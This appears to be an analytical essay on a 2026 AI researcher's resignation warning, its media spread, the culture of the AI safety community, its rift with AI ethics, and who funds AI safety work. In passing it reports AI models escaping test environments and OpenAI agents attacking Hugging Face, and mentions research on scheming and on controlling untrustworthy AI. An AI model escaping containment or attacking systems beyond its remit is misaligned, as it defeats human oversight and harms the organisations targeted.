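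Just under 90 minutes after the first post, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on aligning AI with human intentions, posted that he agreed and put the chance of human extinction at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. In a sentence that got much less attention, he wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about what would follow once AI systems improved themselves. Lichtenberg's article and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a detailed blog post by a pseudonymous software writer, both give the 10% figure without that qualification.

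Other insiders followed. According to Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that people close to the technology tend to grow more concerned as they become more senior. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine such warnings, some from staff at Google DeepMind. Joe Benton, whom Lichtenberg presents as one of Anthropic's safety researchers, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". But according to the Hindustan Times profile of Coxon, Benton had left the company in late August, and the two had been on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His agreement is still some evidence for Coxon's account, though weaker than it would be from a current employee with no connection to Coxon.

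Sceptics were less sure what this agreement meant. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but found his picture of the thinking inside the two laboratories plausible and disconcerting. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him and mocks insiders for routinely putting percentages on an event whose probability nobody has a method for estimating. Many left-leaning critics, according to the article, didn't believe any of it and saw the affair as another attempt by the industry to frighten people.

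### What the view counter counted

Axios reported on 9 September that the thread had more than 115 million views. Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million in Fortune on the afternoon of the 10th, and paddo reported 169 million on the 13th. Most of the views therefore came within about two days.

Those totals belong to the first post, in which Coxon announced that he was leaving. The line about killing us all came two posts later, in a post that showed 24.1 million views in Zeteo's article of 10 September. News outlets often merged the two. Mint gave the later line 125 million views, and Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* gave it 170 million. X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so one person can add several. Lichtenberg's phrase "over 100 million accounts on X" treats each view as a different person with an opinion.

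Still, the resignation drew a real response off the platform. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, though paddo notes that Sanders had started it before Coxon resigned. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Turkey's state broadcaster, TRT Haber, reported in *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026) that the investor Bill Ackman and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang had shared the thread and expressed alarm. Wikipedia had an article on Coxon within a day.

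### Amodei, Huang, Trump and Beijing

Anthropic first issued a routine statement about its strong safeguards. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Altman and Musk also called for pacing. The Wall Street Journal's profile of Coxon, which Hindustan Times reprinted, describes this as rival leaders agreeing to slow down, but Amodei was more guarded in his essay, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

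Paddo compared the two texts and found that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but rejected his solution. Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban and said that the decision should not rest with a private company. Amodei proposed that Anthropic set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch. Paddo concludes that agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing", which seems harsh only five days after the thread. Still, a chief executive can endorse a warning about his own company and keep roughly the same policy.

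Jensen Huang, chief executive of chip maker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but doubted his claims about the future and thought it irresponsible to predict armageddon. Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed, and that whoever won AI would win. The Chinese government dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". The two governments rarely agree about AI, but both rejected the alarm, although each was also concerned about its race with the other.

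### "Not at all"

The charge of coordination began with the timing of the evening's events, which amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter that sides with the White House adviser David Sacks, sets out minute by minute. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive on the resignation at 7.46 pm Eastern time, 18 minutes before Coxon's first post. Within 15 minutes of that post, three people had shared it with comments of their own: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which had helped to shape California's AI legislation, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The fourteenth person to share it with a comment worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, a large funder in the field. Coxon's account had hardly posted before, so they are unlikely to have all been looking at it by chance.

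The newsletter also says that a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who paid for the 2015 conference, supported some of these groups, and that Tallinn led an early investment in Anthropic. It acknowledges that no document shows him directing a post. One of the grants it lists went to the AI Policy Institute, but Wildeford works for the AI Policy Network.

Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley, then reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had been arranging media appearances for Coxon. It cited two people familiar with the matter and an email sent to book him for an interview on 9 September. The firm's past clients include Yudkowsky, from the AI safety community, and Gebru, from the AI ethics community. Coxon answered "Not at all" when the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign.

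In a longer answer to the Journal, Coxon said he had decided on his own to leave and had then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Those people quickly spread his statements. This account is believable, and in giving it he partly conceded the charge. His "Not at all" is hard to reconcile with it, or with the email, unless he thought Baier was asking about his decision to resign rather than the publicity.

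Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued with this community for decades, accepts that Coxon's fear is sincere. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) presents him as a long-time believer who took jobs in the industry and then chose his moment, with an organised movement behind him. The Journal's profile gives a little support to the claim that he was a long-time believer, since he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and moved among London rationalists. The profile fits poorly with the rest of Goertzel's account. A former colleague remembered Coxon as a "normal researcher", and a friend who thought pretraining dangerous had tried and failed to talk him out of working on it.

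Coxon and people in the AI safety community probably prepared the launch. Paddo calls the timing of the Journal's story an ordinary press embargo, of the kind anyone leaving with a message arranges, and notes that Amodei's essay also had a coordinated launch. Preparation explains the attention in the first half hour much better than the attention over the following week. Obsolete goes too far in arguing that no paid campaign could get 100 million views in a day, since otherwise the AI industry would have a better image. A campaign can set off attention that it could never have bought. But advocates had wanted this kind of attention for years without getting it.

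### Why this warning and not the others

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his warning drew about a million views in two days. Coxon reached a much larger audience than either of them, despite not having worked on safety.

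Paddo's answer is that colleagues confirmed what Coxon said. The head of alignment research endorsed it with a number, which made it a disclosure rather than one person's claim. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people hide a belief because they fear the consequences of voicing it, then speak up once they see others do so safely. This fits what happened inside the companies. In an interview that The Bhutanese carried, Coxon says he discussed leaving with many colleagues, who broadly agreed about the danger but had resigned themselves to the race. The theory explains less about the public, who could already read that insiders agreed in May 2023, when Amodei and Altman signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. The 1,100 employees in July had not drawn a comparable public response either.

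Coxon told Wired that it was "basically a question of timing", and pointed to the recent escapes of AI models from test environments. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) quotes the remark after observing that nothing in his statement was new. The evidence account would predict this, since it holds that a warning spreads once people have seen something to be warned about. The July letter is a problem for this account too, because its signatories wrote after some of the same incidents.

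Lichtenberg instead points to a change in the audience. When Hinton left Google, most people were still astonished by ChatGPT, and data centres were not a political issue. Several trackers show American opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. Over the summer the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. By September Coxon was addressing a public that already had a grievance against the companies he named. This explanation adds a trigger to the everyday account, and it would explain why politicians of both parties responded so fast, but not why they responded to a warning about extinction, which has little to do with electricity bills.

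Luck may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's description of an *availability cascade*, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they meet it, so they repeat it, and others then meet it more often. In the related *information cascade*, people see that many others have accepted a claim and stop weighing their own evidence. Small accidents, such as which large account shares a post first, can start either kind. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the reach of Coxon's thread does not make him more credible than Sharma.

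The wording of the three resignations probably mattered more than paddo allows in treating them as the same warning. Leike criticized a company's priorities, and Sharma's phrase was very general. Coxon wrote that two named companies were gambling with "our lives", which any reader could take personally. He had also given up his Anthropic shares, though he kept those in OpenAI. Nobody can say how much each difference contributed, because there is only one success to compare with a handful of failures, and the cases differ in half a dozen ways.

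### A share sale and a protest

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an $81 billion initial public offering, the largest on record. Coxon joined protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters who wanted a ban on models that build their own successors. He now thought only political action would slow AI companies. Ten days earlier, at Stanford, he had called his OpenAI shares "blood money", then added "I like money, bro". After some ridicule, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports.

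Some of the warnings between the pause letter and this protest may have strengthened later ones. Coxon, for example, says he took note when Kokotajlo left OpenAI. But the order of events is not enough to show influence. Sunak announced the Bletchley summit about a week after the 2023 statement on extinction, but he had already discussed "existential threats" with the heads of the leading laboratories six days before the statement appeared. Organisers also choose their dates. The protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, so part of the attention they received was due to financial reporters already covering the company.

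Sharma resigned in the same weeks that Americans turned against data centres, but nobody credits him with that change because hardly anyone saw his post. If it had reached 169 million views, commentators would very likely have named it as the cause, even though opinion would have followed the same curve. Coxon's posts, then, may have changed what a great many people thought about AI, or people who had changed their minds months earlier may have thought the posts worth sharing.

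## What interviews and close reading show about the communities

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues published in the online journal First Monday in 2024, opens with an imagined student whose path resembles Jacob Coxon's. The student joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, chooses a career in reducing AI risk and ends up building language models at a technology company. The student then notices that the community that influenced these choices is also shaping what companies, journalists and officials think about AI.

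### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina uses the term *epistemic culture* for the habits and arrangements by which a field decides what it knows. She found that particle physicists and molecular biologists differed even in what they meant by an experiment. Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, scholars of existential risk and *longtermists* (who give great moral weight to people in the far future) have merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: online community-building through career advice and forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The team formed at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, where it also studied how people work in *alignment*, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the goals people intend.

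In the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed explained the timing of the study. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she kept meeting members of this close-knit community at AI events, though it was outside the mainstream. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried started giving the community large sums through his FTX Future Fund, and she wanted to see what effect the money would have. Computer science professors used some of it to take a term off teaching, and they thought of it as just another grant. She asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, but the community kept growing, so it did not depend on Bankman-Fried's money.

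Online community-building is the easiest of the four to follow step by step. Career advisers such as the charity 80,000 Hours direct people towards the field, many of whom start to read and write on LessWrong. Other users vote on their posts, and votes from users with a good record count for more. The AI Alignment Forum is smaller and ranks above LessWrong. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, people who want to join it must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators say that a job in alignment is not enough to get in.

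One attraction of these rules is that a talented 19-year-old with no degree can be heard, as Yudkowsky once was, and a professor gets no special treatment. But the people who judge newcomers' work mostly accept the premises already, and a newcomer who thinks the premises are wrong has to win their trust first. Reading groups can have a similar effect. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post by someone inside the field, warns that participants may skim the texts, or notice that they are confused, and still leave believing the conclusions.

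Forecasting turns such beliefs into numbers and dates that journalists and officials can repeat and outsiders can dispute. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried half were specialists who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly generalists with strong forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. They read each other's arguments and looked for events before 2030 that ought to change their minds, but by the end neither side's views had changed much. This result fits poorly with the idea that anyone who hears the evidence becomes worried, and with the idea that the worried have never heard a good counter-argument.

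Prize competitions can be open to dissent. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund published an estimate of a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of AI, and with it most of its future, if AI as general as human intelligence arrived by 2070. It offered up to $1.5 million for an essay that shifted its figures far enough. The fund collapsed within two months. Another donor, Open Philanthropy, ran a smaller contest the next year and gave both first prizes to essays that challenged common views in the community. One argued that financial markets were not pricing in an economic transformation by AI within 30 years, and the other that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden, dangerous jump in AI's abilities. But the donor sets the question, so a researcher who thinks nobody can put a meaningful probability on extinction has nothing to enter.

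### What the community said back

The study drew little response. When someone shared its introduction on one of the community's forums, the main complaint was that it was hard to read and its point hard to find. A more serious objection is that the description would fit almost any field. Medical students also learn from mentors, read set texts and compete for prizes, and much of what they come to believe is true. The physicists Knorr Cetina studied had an epistemic culture too, and people don't generally take that as a reason to doubt that the particles exist.

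Ahmed thinks concealment makes this case different. She told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to play down a project's links to effective altruism or not mention them. She gave no count, so it is hard to know how common the advice was. If it was common, some officials and reporters will have mistaken members of one network for independent voices, as they could easily have done with the 2015 signatories.

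The study appeared in a special issue edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who place themselves near the AI ethics community. They told Hendrix that papers about power in AI had struggled to get past reviewers at computing venues, who found them too negative. So they gathered these papers in one issue, and the contributors reviewed one another's work. The AI safety community built a similar network on a larger scale when universities would not take it seriously. Readers should know that the study describes a rival community, though this doesn't make its findings wrong.

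Fieldwork of this kind is good evidence of how people come to hold a belief and what they gain by holding it, but it can't establish whether AI is dangerous, because that depends on the machines themselves. How the concern reached the public is also uncertain. Ahmed and colleagues point to members who now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so the communities have very plausibly influenced officials. But a reader in 2026 may have heard of the danger from Geoffrey Hinton, who spent his career in mainstream AI research and did not come from the communities' reading groups.

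### Did the field wall itself off?

Transformer's late-2025 article started a wider argument about the drawbacks of these separate institutions. At first the field had little choice about being separate. David Krueger of the University of Montreal recalls that most academics dismissed people who worried about existential risk as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared the feeling to being suspicious of someone recruiting for a religion. Later, speed and money kept the field outside academia. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

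Academia had become friendlier by then, but some safety researchers still stayed away. Krueger had asked those outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, and they told him that they did not know how to write such papers, were too busy, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The last answer is the worrying one. Language researchers complain that newcomers from AI safety keep rediscovering methods that their own field already has. Transformer also quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming" (an AI secretly pursuing its own ends) with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which scientists who hoped their chimpanzees could talk read too much into the animals' signs. The paper takes scheming seriously and calls for better experiments, but warns that a small group of friends who all expect powerful AI soon will see what they expect.

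Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attack on its main claim. Nine discussed their limitations properly. Ten papers is a very small sample, Navaie coded them alone, and he had no matching sample from the rest of AI, where replication is also rare. His result supports the view that alignment research needs more checking, but it can't show that insularity is the reason for the lack of it.

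Some of the strongest complaints about these communities come from their own members. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer spoke to 17 researchers between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked, among other things, what mistakes their movement had made. Their answers included insularity, too much abstract argument, bad messaging and closeness to the leading AI companies. The interviewer cautions that this was a loose collection of conversations and that everyone in it already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. *Disciplined iconoclasm*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges people who want to change the world's ideas to submit their own to journals and conferences. Transformer, which published an attack on the field's insularity, gets most of its money from the field's best-known donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). This funding shows that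 the field is not closed to criticism, although one could also say that this criticism came from within it.

### Safety and ethics

In 2020, *Activism by the AI Community* still described a single community, whose achievements included both the 2015 Puerto Rico conference and the AI Now Institute, a leading critic of corporate and police uses of AI. By 2023 the two sides had moved far apart, as Timnit Gebru's objections to the pause letter showed.

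People on the ethics side think that AI safety overlooks questions of power, including who builds these systems, who profits, and who is already getting hurt. They also argue that talk of extinction diverts attention and money from the people being hurt, a claim that experimenters have since tested. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) want researchers to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how institutions use AI. Émile Torres and Gebru trace the leading AI companies to a bundle of beliefs that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. Torres, a philosopher who left the movement after ten years, told Hendrix that without these beliefs hardly anyone would be trying to build human-level AI, which would mean that the people warning of the danger helped to cause it.

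The safety side replies that an AI system audited for bias could still slip out of control, and that a catastrophe nobody survives cannot be corrected. Its engineers also find it hard to turn calls for justice or inclusion into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the scoping argument. Each side complains partly that the other has answered a different question.

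Roytburg and Miller also measured the separation. They sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by their vocabulary and found that 83.1% of collaborations joined authors from the same camp. The gap is real but narrower than that number suggests, since just over half of the authors they analysed had used vocabulary from both camps. They emphasise the few people who connect the two, because 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps. But when they shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure was still 53%.

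The argument over who counts as an expert is partly about labels. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces part of the conflict to disputes over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, because the answer affects who gets funding and a hearing from officials. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) starts from the simplest definition, that any research meant to reduce harm from AI is AI safety. Research on biased hiring software would then qualify, though many safety organisations speak as if only work on future catastrophes did. Within ethics, work with numbers and code has higher standing, according to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), which asks technical researchers to be open about what their methods cannot capture. Burrell, who has a computer science degree herself, told Hendrix that it was dangerous to let people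 with such degrees make all the decisions.

The AI safety and AI ethics camps work on many of the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,550 papers and found both camps studying how to explain a model's decisions, why benchmarks mislead, and where governance falls short. The safety papers have also become more like the ethics papers over time, although the measured similarity may reflect AI writing tools that make everyone's prose alike. The two camps now have a joint body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but Roytburg and Miller note that its call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

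### Whom to persuade

In spring 2022, the organisers of a $20,000 contest on LessWrong asked for short, convincing arguments about AI risk aimed at machine-learning researchers, technology executives and policymakers. They did not mention the general public, and few people in the field would have found that odd.

A few companies and some officials made the decisions about advanced AI, so talking to one research director might matter more than reaching a million newspaper readers. Addressing a mass audience also seemed risky. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism had advised against spreading complicated ideas through mass media because they arrive distorted, as they had in the "Terminator centre" headlines. If one political party took up the cause, the other might reject it. Some people also feared that publicising how powerful AI would become might encourage others to build it. This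 fear had some basis, since Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting him and many others interested in human-level AI.

Another insider writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* that rationalists admire "wizard power", such as the ability to produce original research, more than "king power", the ability to raise money and lead people. A community with these preferences produces more theorists than campaigners.

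The Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further than most in both secrecy and public advocacy. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Two years later it reported that its main line of work had largely failed. After ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023, its leaders found the public and politicians far more willing to listen than they had expected. They also no longer believed that technical research could succeed in time unless governments slowed AI down. Early in 2024 the institute ranked policy and communications above research and set out to persuade the major powers to halt frontier AI development. The bestseller by Yudkowsky and Soares followed from that decision. Others took up public campaigning at about the same time, including PauseAI, which began organising street protests in 2023.

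The inside route had some success. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw signs of the community's influence in an AI roadmap from a bipartisan group of senators, which included a section on safeguards against AI risks. But relying on that route left the field badly prepared to address a general audience. One reader who replied to Transformer's article on insularity complained that researchers release raw technical papers and appeal to billions of future lives but tell few human stories. The reader said climate scientists had at least learned to make themselves understood.

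Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after the attack on Altman's house in April 2026, says the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. PauseAI condemned the violence without reservation. A coalition might have given the attacker something else to do, or it might have carried the same warning to many more people in the same state of mind. One attack cannot show which is more likely, and people who had argued for staying quiet could have cited it as easily as those who wanted to speak up sooner.

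## What grant records show about who paid

Anyone can check part of the donor account against public records. American charities file yearly tax returns that list their larger grants, and some of the foundations that support AI safety also publish a page for each grant, with the sum, the recipient and a short description of its purpose. Private gifts, investments and consultants' fees mostly go undisclosed. Critics therefore know most about the donors who publish most. Coefficient Giving, the donor they attack most often, publishes a good deal.

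### Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's fortune supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. A lot of that went to global health and farm animal welfare. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it became interested in AI about ten years ago because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome", though the interest struck people as weird at the time.

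Grants for work on AI were modest until recently. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports AI funding of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and an expected total of over $1 billion for 2026. The money is for technical safety research, security and building up the field. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Other donors supplied over $200 million of its 2025 giving across all causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The letter presents the organization's change of name as a sign that other donors are joining in.

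Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund is far smaller, but Tallinn is more open about wanting to restrict AI. His priorities include speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches.

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants in 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it about $665 million worth of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. The institute now makes grants itself. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in a database of funders, lists $1.5 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, the joint body of the safety and ethics camps, and $2.95 million for the Improve the News Foundation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, also founded the Improve the News Foundation, so the public record of that grant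 shows a conflict of interest.

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the main funders apart from the Future of Life Institute. Many of its figures are best guesses:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
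| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |

With the smaller funders included, the 2025 column totals roughly $550 million, more than 70% of it from Coefficient. The bulletin's figure for Coefficient is $400 million, while Coefficient's own is $351 million, probably because the bulletin added up two whole funds and Coefficient counted only certain kinds of work. Since two counts of one donor in one year differ by $49 million, totals for dozens of donors over a decade are unlikely to be accurate beyond the first digit.

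When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it listed three of these donors as investors: Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The Center has since become Macroscopic Ventures, and EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* confirms that it invested in Anthropic's first two rounds. These donors have paid for warnings about advanced AI and have also owned part of a company that builds it. Critics see a scheme in this, but the investments are also consistent with the donors believing that a careful company would make AI safer.

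### What the donors bought

Most of the large recent grants paid for research. Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three years. Coefficient also approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved that grant 12 days after first discussing the idea with the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman. A typical grant now needs approval from only the employee who investigated it and one other person.

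Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, received $36 million in November 2025, and Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought Redwood in to help investigate. Berger told Smith that such capacity "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to think who else would have funded Redwood for five years. This is good evidence for the narrower claim that many of the organisations would not exist without a few rich people, but it is not evidence that the attack was less serious than Redwood thought.

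Money is making the field of AI risk grow in 2026, as sceptics say, but this was mostly untrue in 2005. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes had existed for a decade or more when Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants in 2015, so the concern came before the large donor. The funder, now called Coefficient, says that part of its job is to create organisations it thinks should exist. It is looking for founders, especially among people who work at the leading AI companies, and it urges the groups it already supports to ask for more money.

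Policy was an early priority. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes scholarships, career advice and training for governments, meant to put more capable people in place before AI transforms the world. This funding brought the first damaging press in 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which was funding fellows who worked on AI in Democratic senators' offices (Tani, 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). A senator's adviser on AI may owe the job to a donor with firm views about AI, and few of the people the adviser meets will know it.

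Horizon calls itself nonpartisan and says its fellows answer to the offices that host them. Outside bodies have paid for scientists to work in Congress since 1973, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science began its fellowships. Later in 2023, Politico reported that companies including Google and Microsoft were supporting the association's own AI fellows in Congress. These other fellowships don't remove the conflict of interest, but they make Horizon look much less unusual. Open Philanthropy disliked Politico's coverage enough to hire more political communications staff. Tani mentions the change of name alongside the hiring, and Berger concedes that the effective altruism label "has a lot of baggage".

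### From half a billion dollars to $2.9 billion

The best-known attempt to total the funding is by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who documents alarmist AI coverage. In *2023*, a Techdirt essay on what she called the year of AI panic, she used the funders' own websites and public donation lists to estimate that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars on AI existential risk since 2014. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. She reasonably left out funding for work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation, because she wanted to measure one movement.

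A later summary reached $883 million. She then noticed that neither total included Buterin's gift. In a post on X, preserved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, she added $665 million to each, bringing them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. That one donation makes up more than half of the lower figure. A gift of that size can pay for decades of work, so the new totals include money that the institute has not yet spent. Counting both the gift and the grants the institute makes from it would also count some dollars twice. *AI safety funder bulletin* warns of the same problem in its own table, because Coefficient gives money to organisations that make grants themselves.

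By October 2026 Weiss-Blatt's total had grown to $2.879 billion. It combines past grants, transfers between organisations and projected spending, so it does not measure what anyone has spent, let alone what anyone has spent on frightening the public. Coefficient's planned spending for 2026 alone could explain a large part of the growth since her earlier totals, and judging by its published examples, that money is for laboratories and computing time.

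The grants that were plainly for communication are tiny by comparison. In August 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $288,000 to a centre that put journalists in touch with AI safety experts, as Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — AI Safety Communications Centre* records. A grant for journalism fellowships a month later eventually came to $999,000. Together with the Future of Life Institute's support for Improve the News, these grants total about $4.2 million, less than 3% of the single grant to Resolution. A full count would find more. It is also hard to separate communication grants from others, because reporters quote Epoch's charts, and Redwood's findings about Hugging Face made news. Still, treating the $2.879 billion as an advertising budget probably overstates spending on communication by a factor of ten or more.

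Other people's totals are less reliable. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, claimed that a network of donors around Coefficient had already spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. The New York Post used the figures in an article about spending by "doomers". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls this "deceptive even for them", which seems fair. Coefficient has given about $7 billion to all causes in its history, and $5.9 billion is twice Weiss-Blatt's generous total for AI. The number makes sense only if it includes causes such as malaria prevention and chicken welfare. The Bull Moose Project's own figure for candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations was $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

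### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, drew on Weiss-Blatt's research to claim on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with $1 billion of "propaganda money". As evidence he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought that AI did more good than harm, against 39% in the United States. Weiss-Blatt agrees that the movement is "top down".

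In Roytburg's (2025) Fortune article, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that the foundation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on both. This defends its motives but doesn't address its influence. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave a better answer. He said most people who fear AI worry about the risks of cheating, bias and lost jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". If donors had shaped the public's fears, people would presumably worry more about the risks the donors care about.

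The poll is also weak evidence for Sacks's argument. According to Stanford University's AI Index, which reported the same survey, only 40% of Canadians and 36% of people in the Netherlands thought AI did more good than harm. The donors have spent far less in those countries than in Washington and San Francisco, yet people there are about as wary as Americans. China differs from all three countries in many ways other than the absence of Dustin Moskovitz's funding.

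Sacks also takes a side in this contest by backing Innovation Council Action. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the group plans to score legislators on their support for Trump's AI agenda and spend money based on the scores. The industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). By the autumn of 2026, attacks on effective altruism were so frequent that Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *AI #189*, called them the main strategy for stopping insiders from speaking out. He considers them ad hominem, and many are, but readers judging an expert's independence have a legitimate interest in who pays the expert.

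### Fellowships in newsrooms

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, pays early-career reporters up to $70,000 a year and places them in newsrooms for nine months. Newspapers are short of money, so a free junior reporter who understands AI is attractive to them. Hosts have included Bloomberg, The Guardian, TIME and The Verge. The center also gives grants of up to $15,000 for individual projects, supports senior writers, and started the publication Transformer.

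Nearly all the donors described above have supported the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and a fund for effective altruist infrastructure. It also lists donors from outside the movement, such as the family foundation of the economist Robert Shiller. Tarbell refuses anonymous gifts above $10,000, according to its fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. It returned $28,650 in September 2026 because Manifund, the platform that had collected the money, had hired Caroline Ellison, who had worked with Sam Bankman-Fried and pleaded guilty to fraud.

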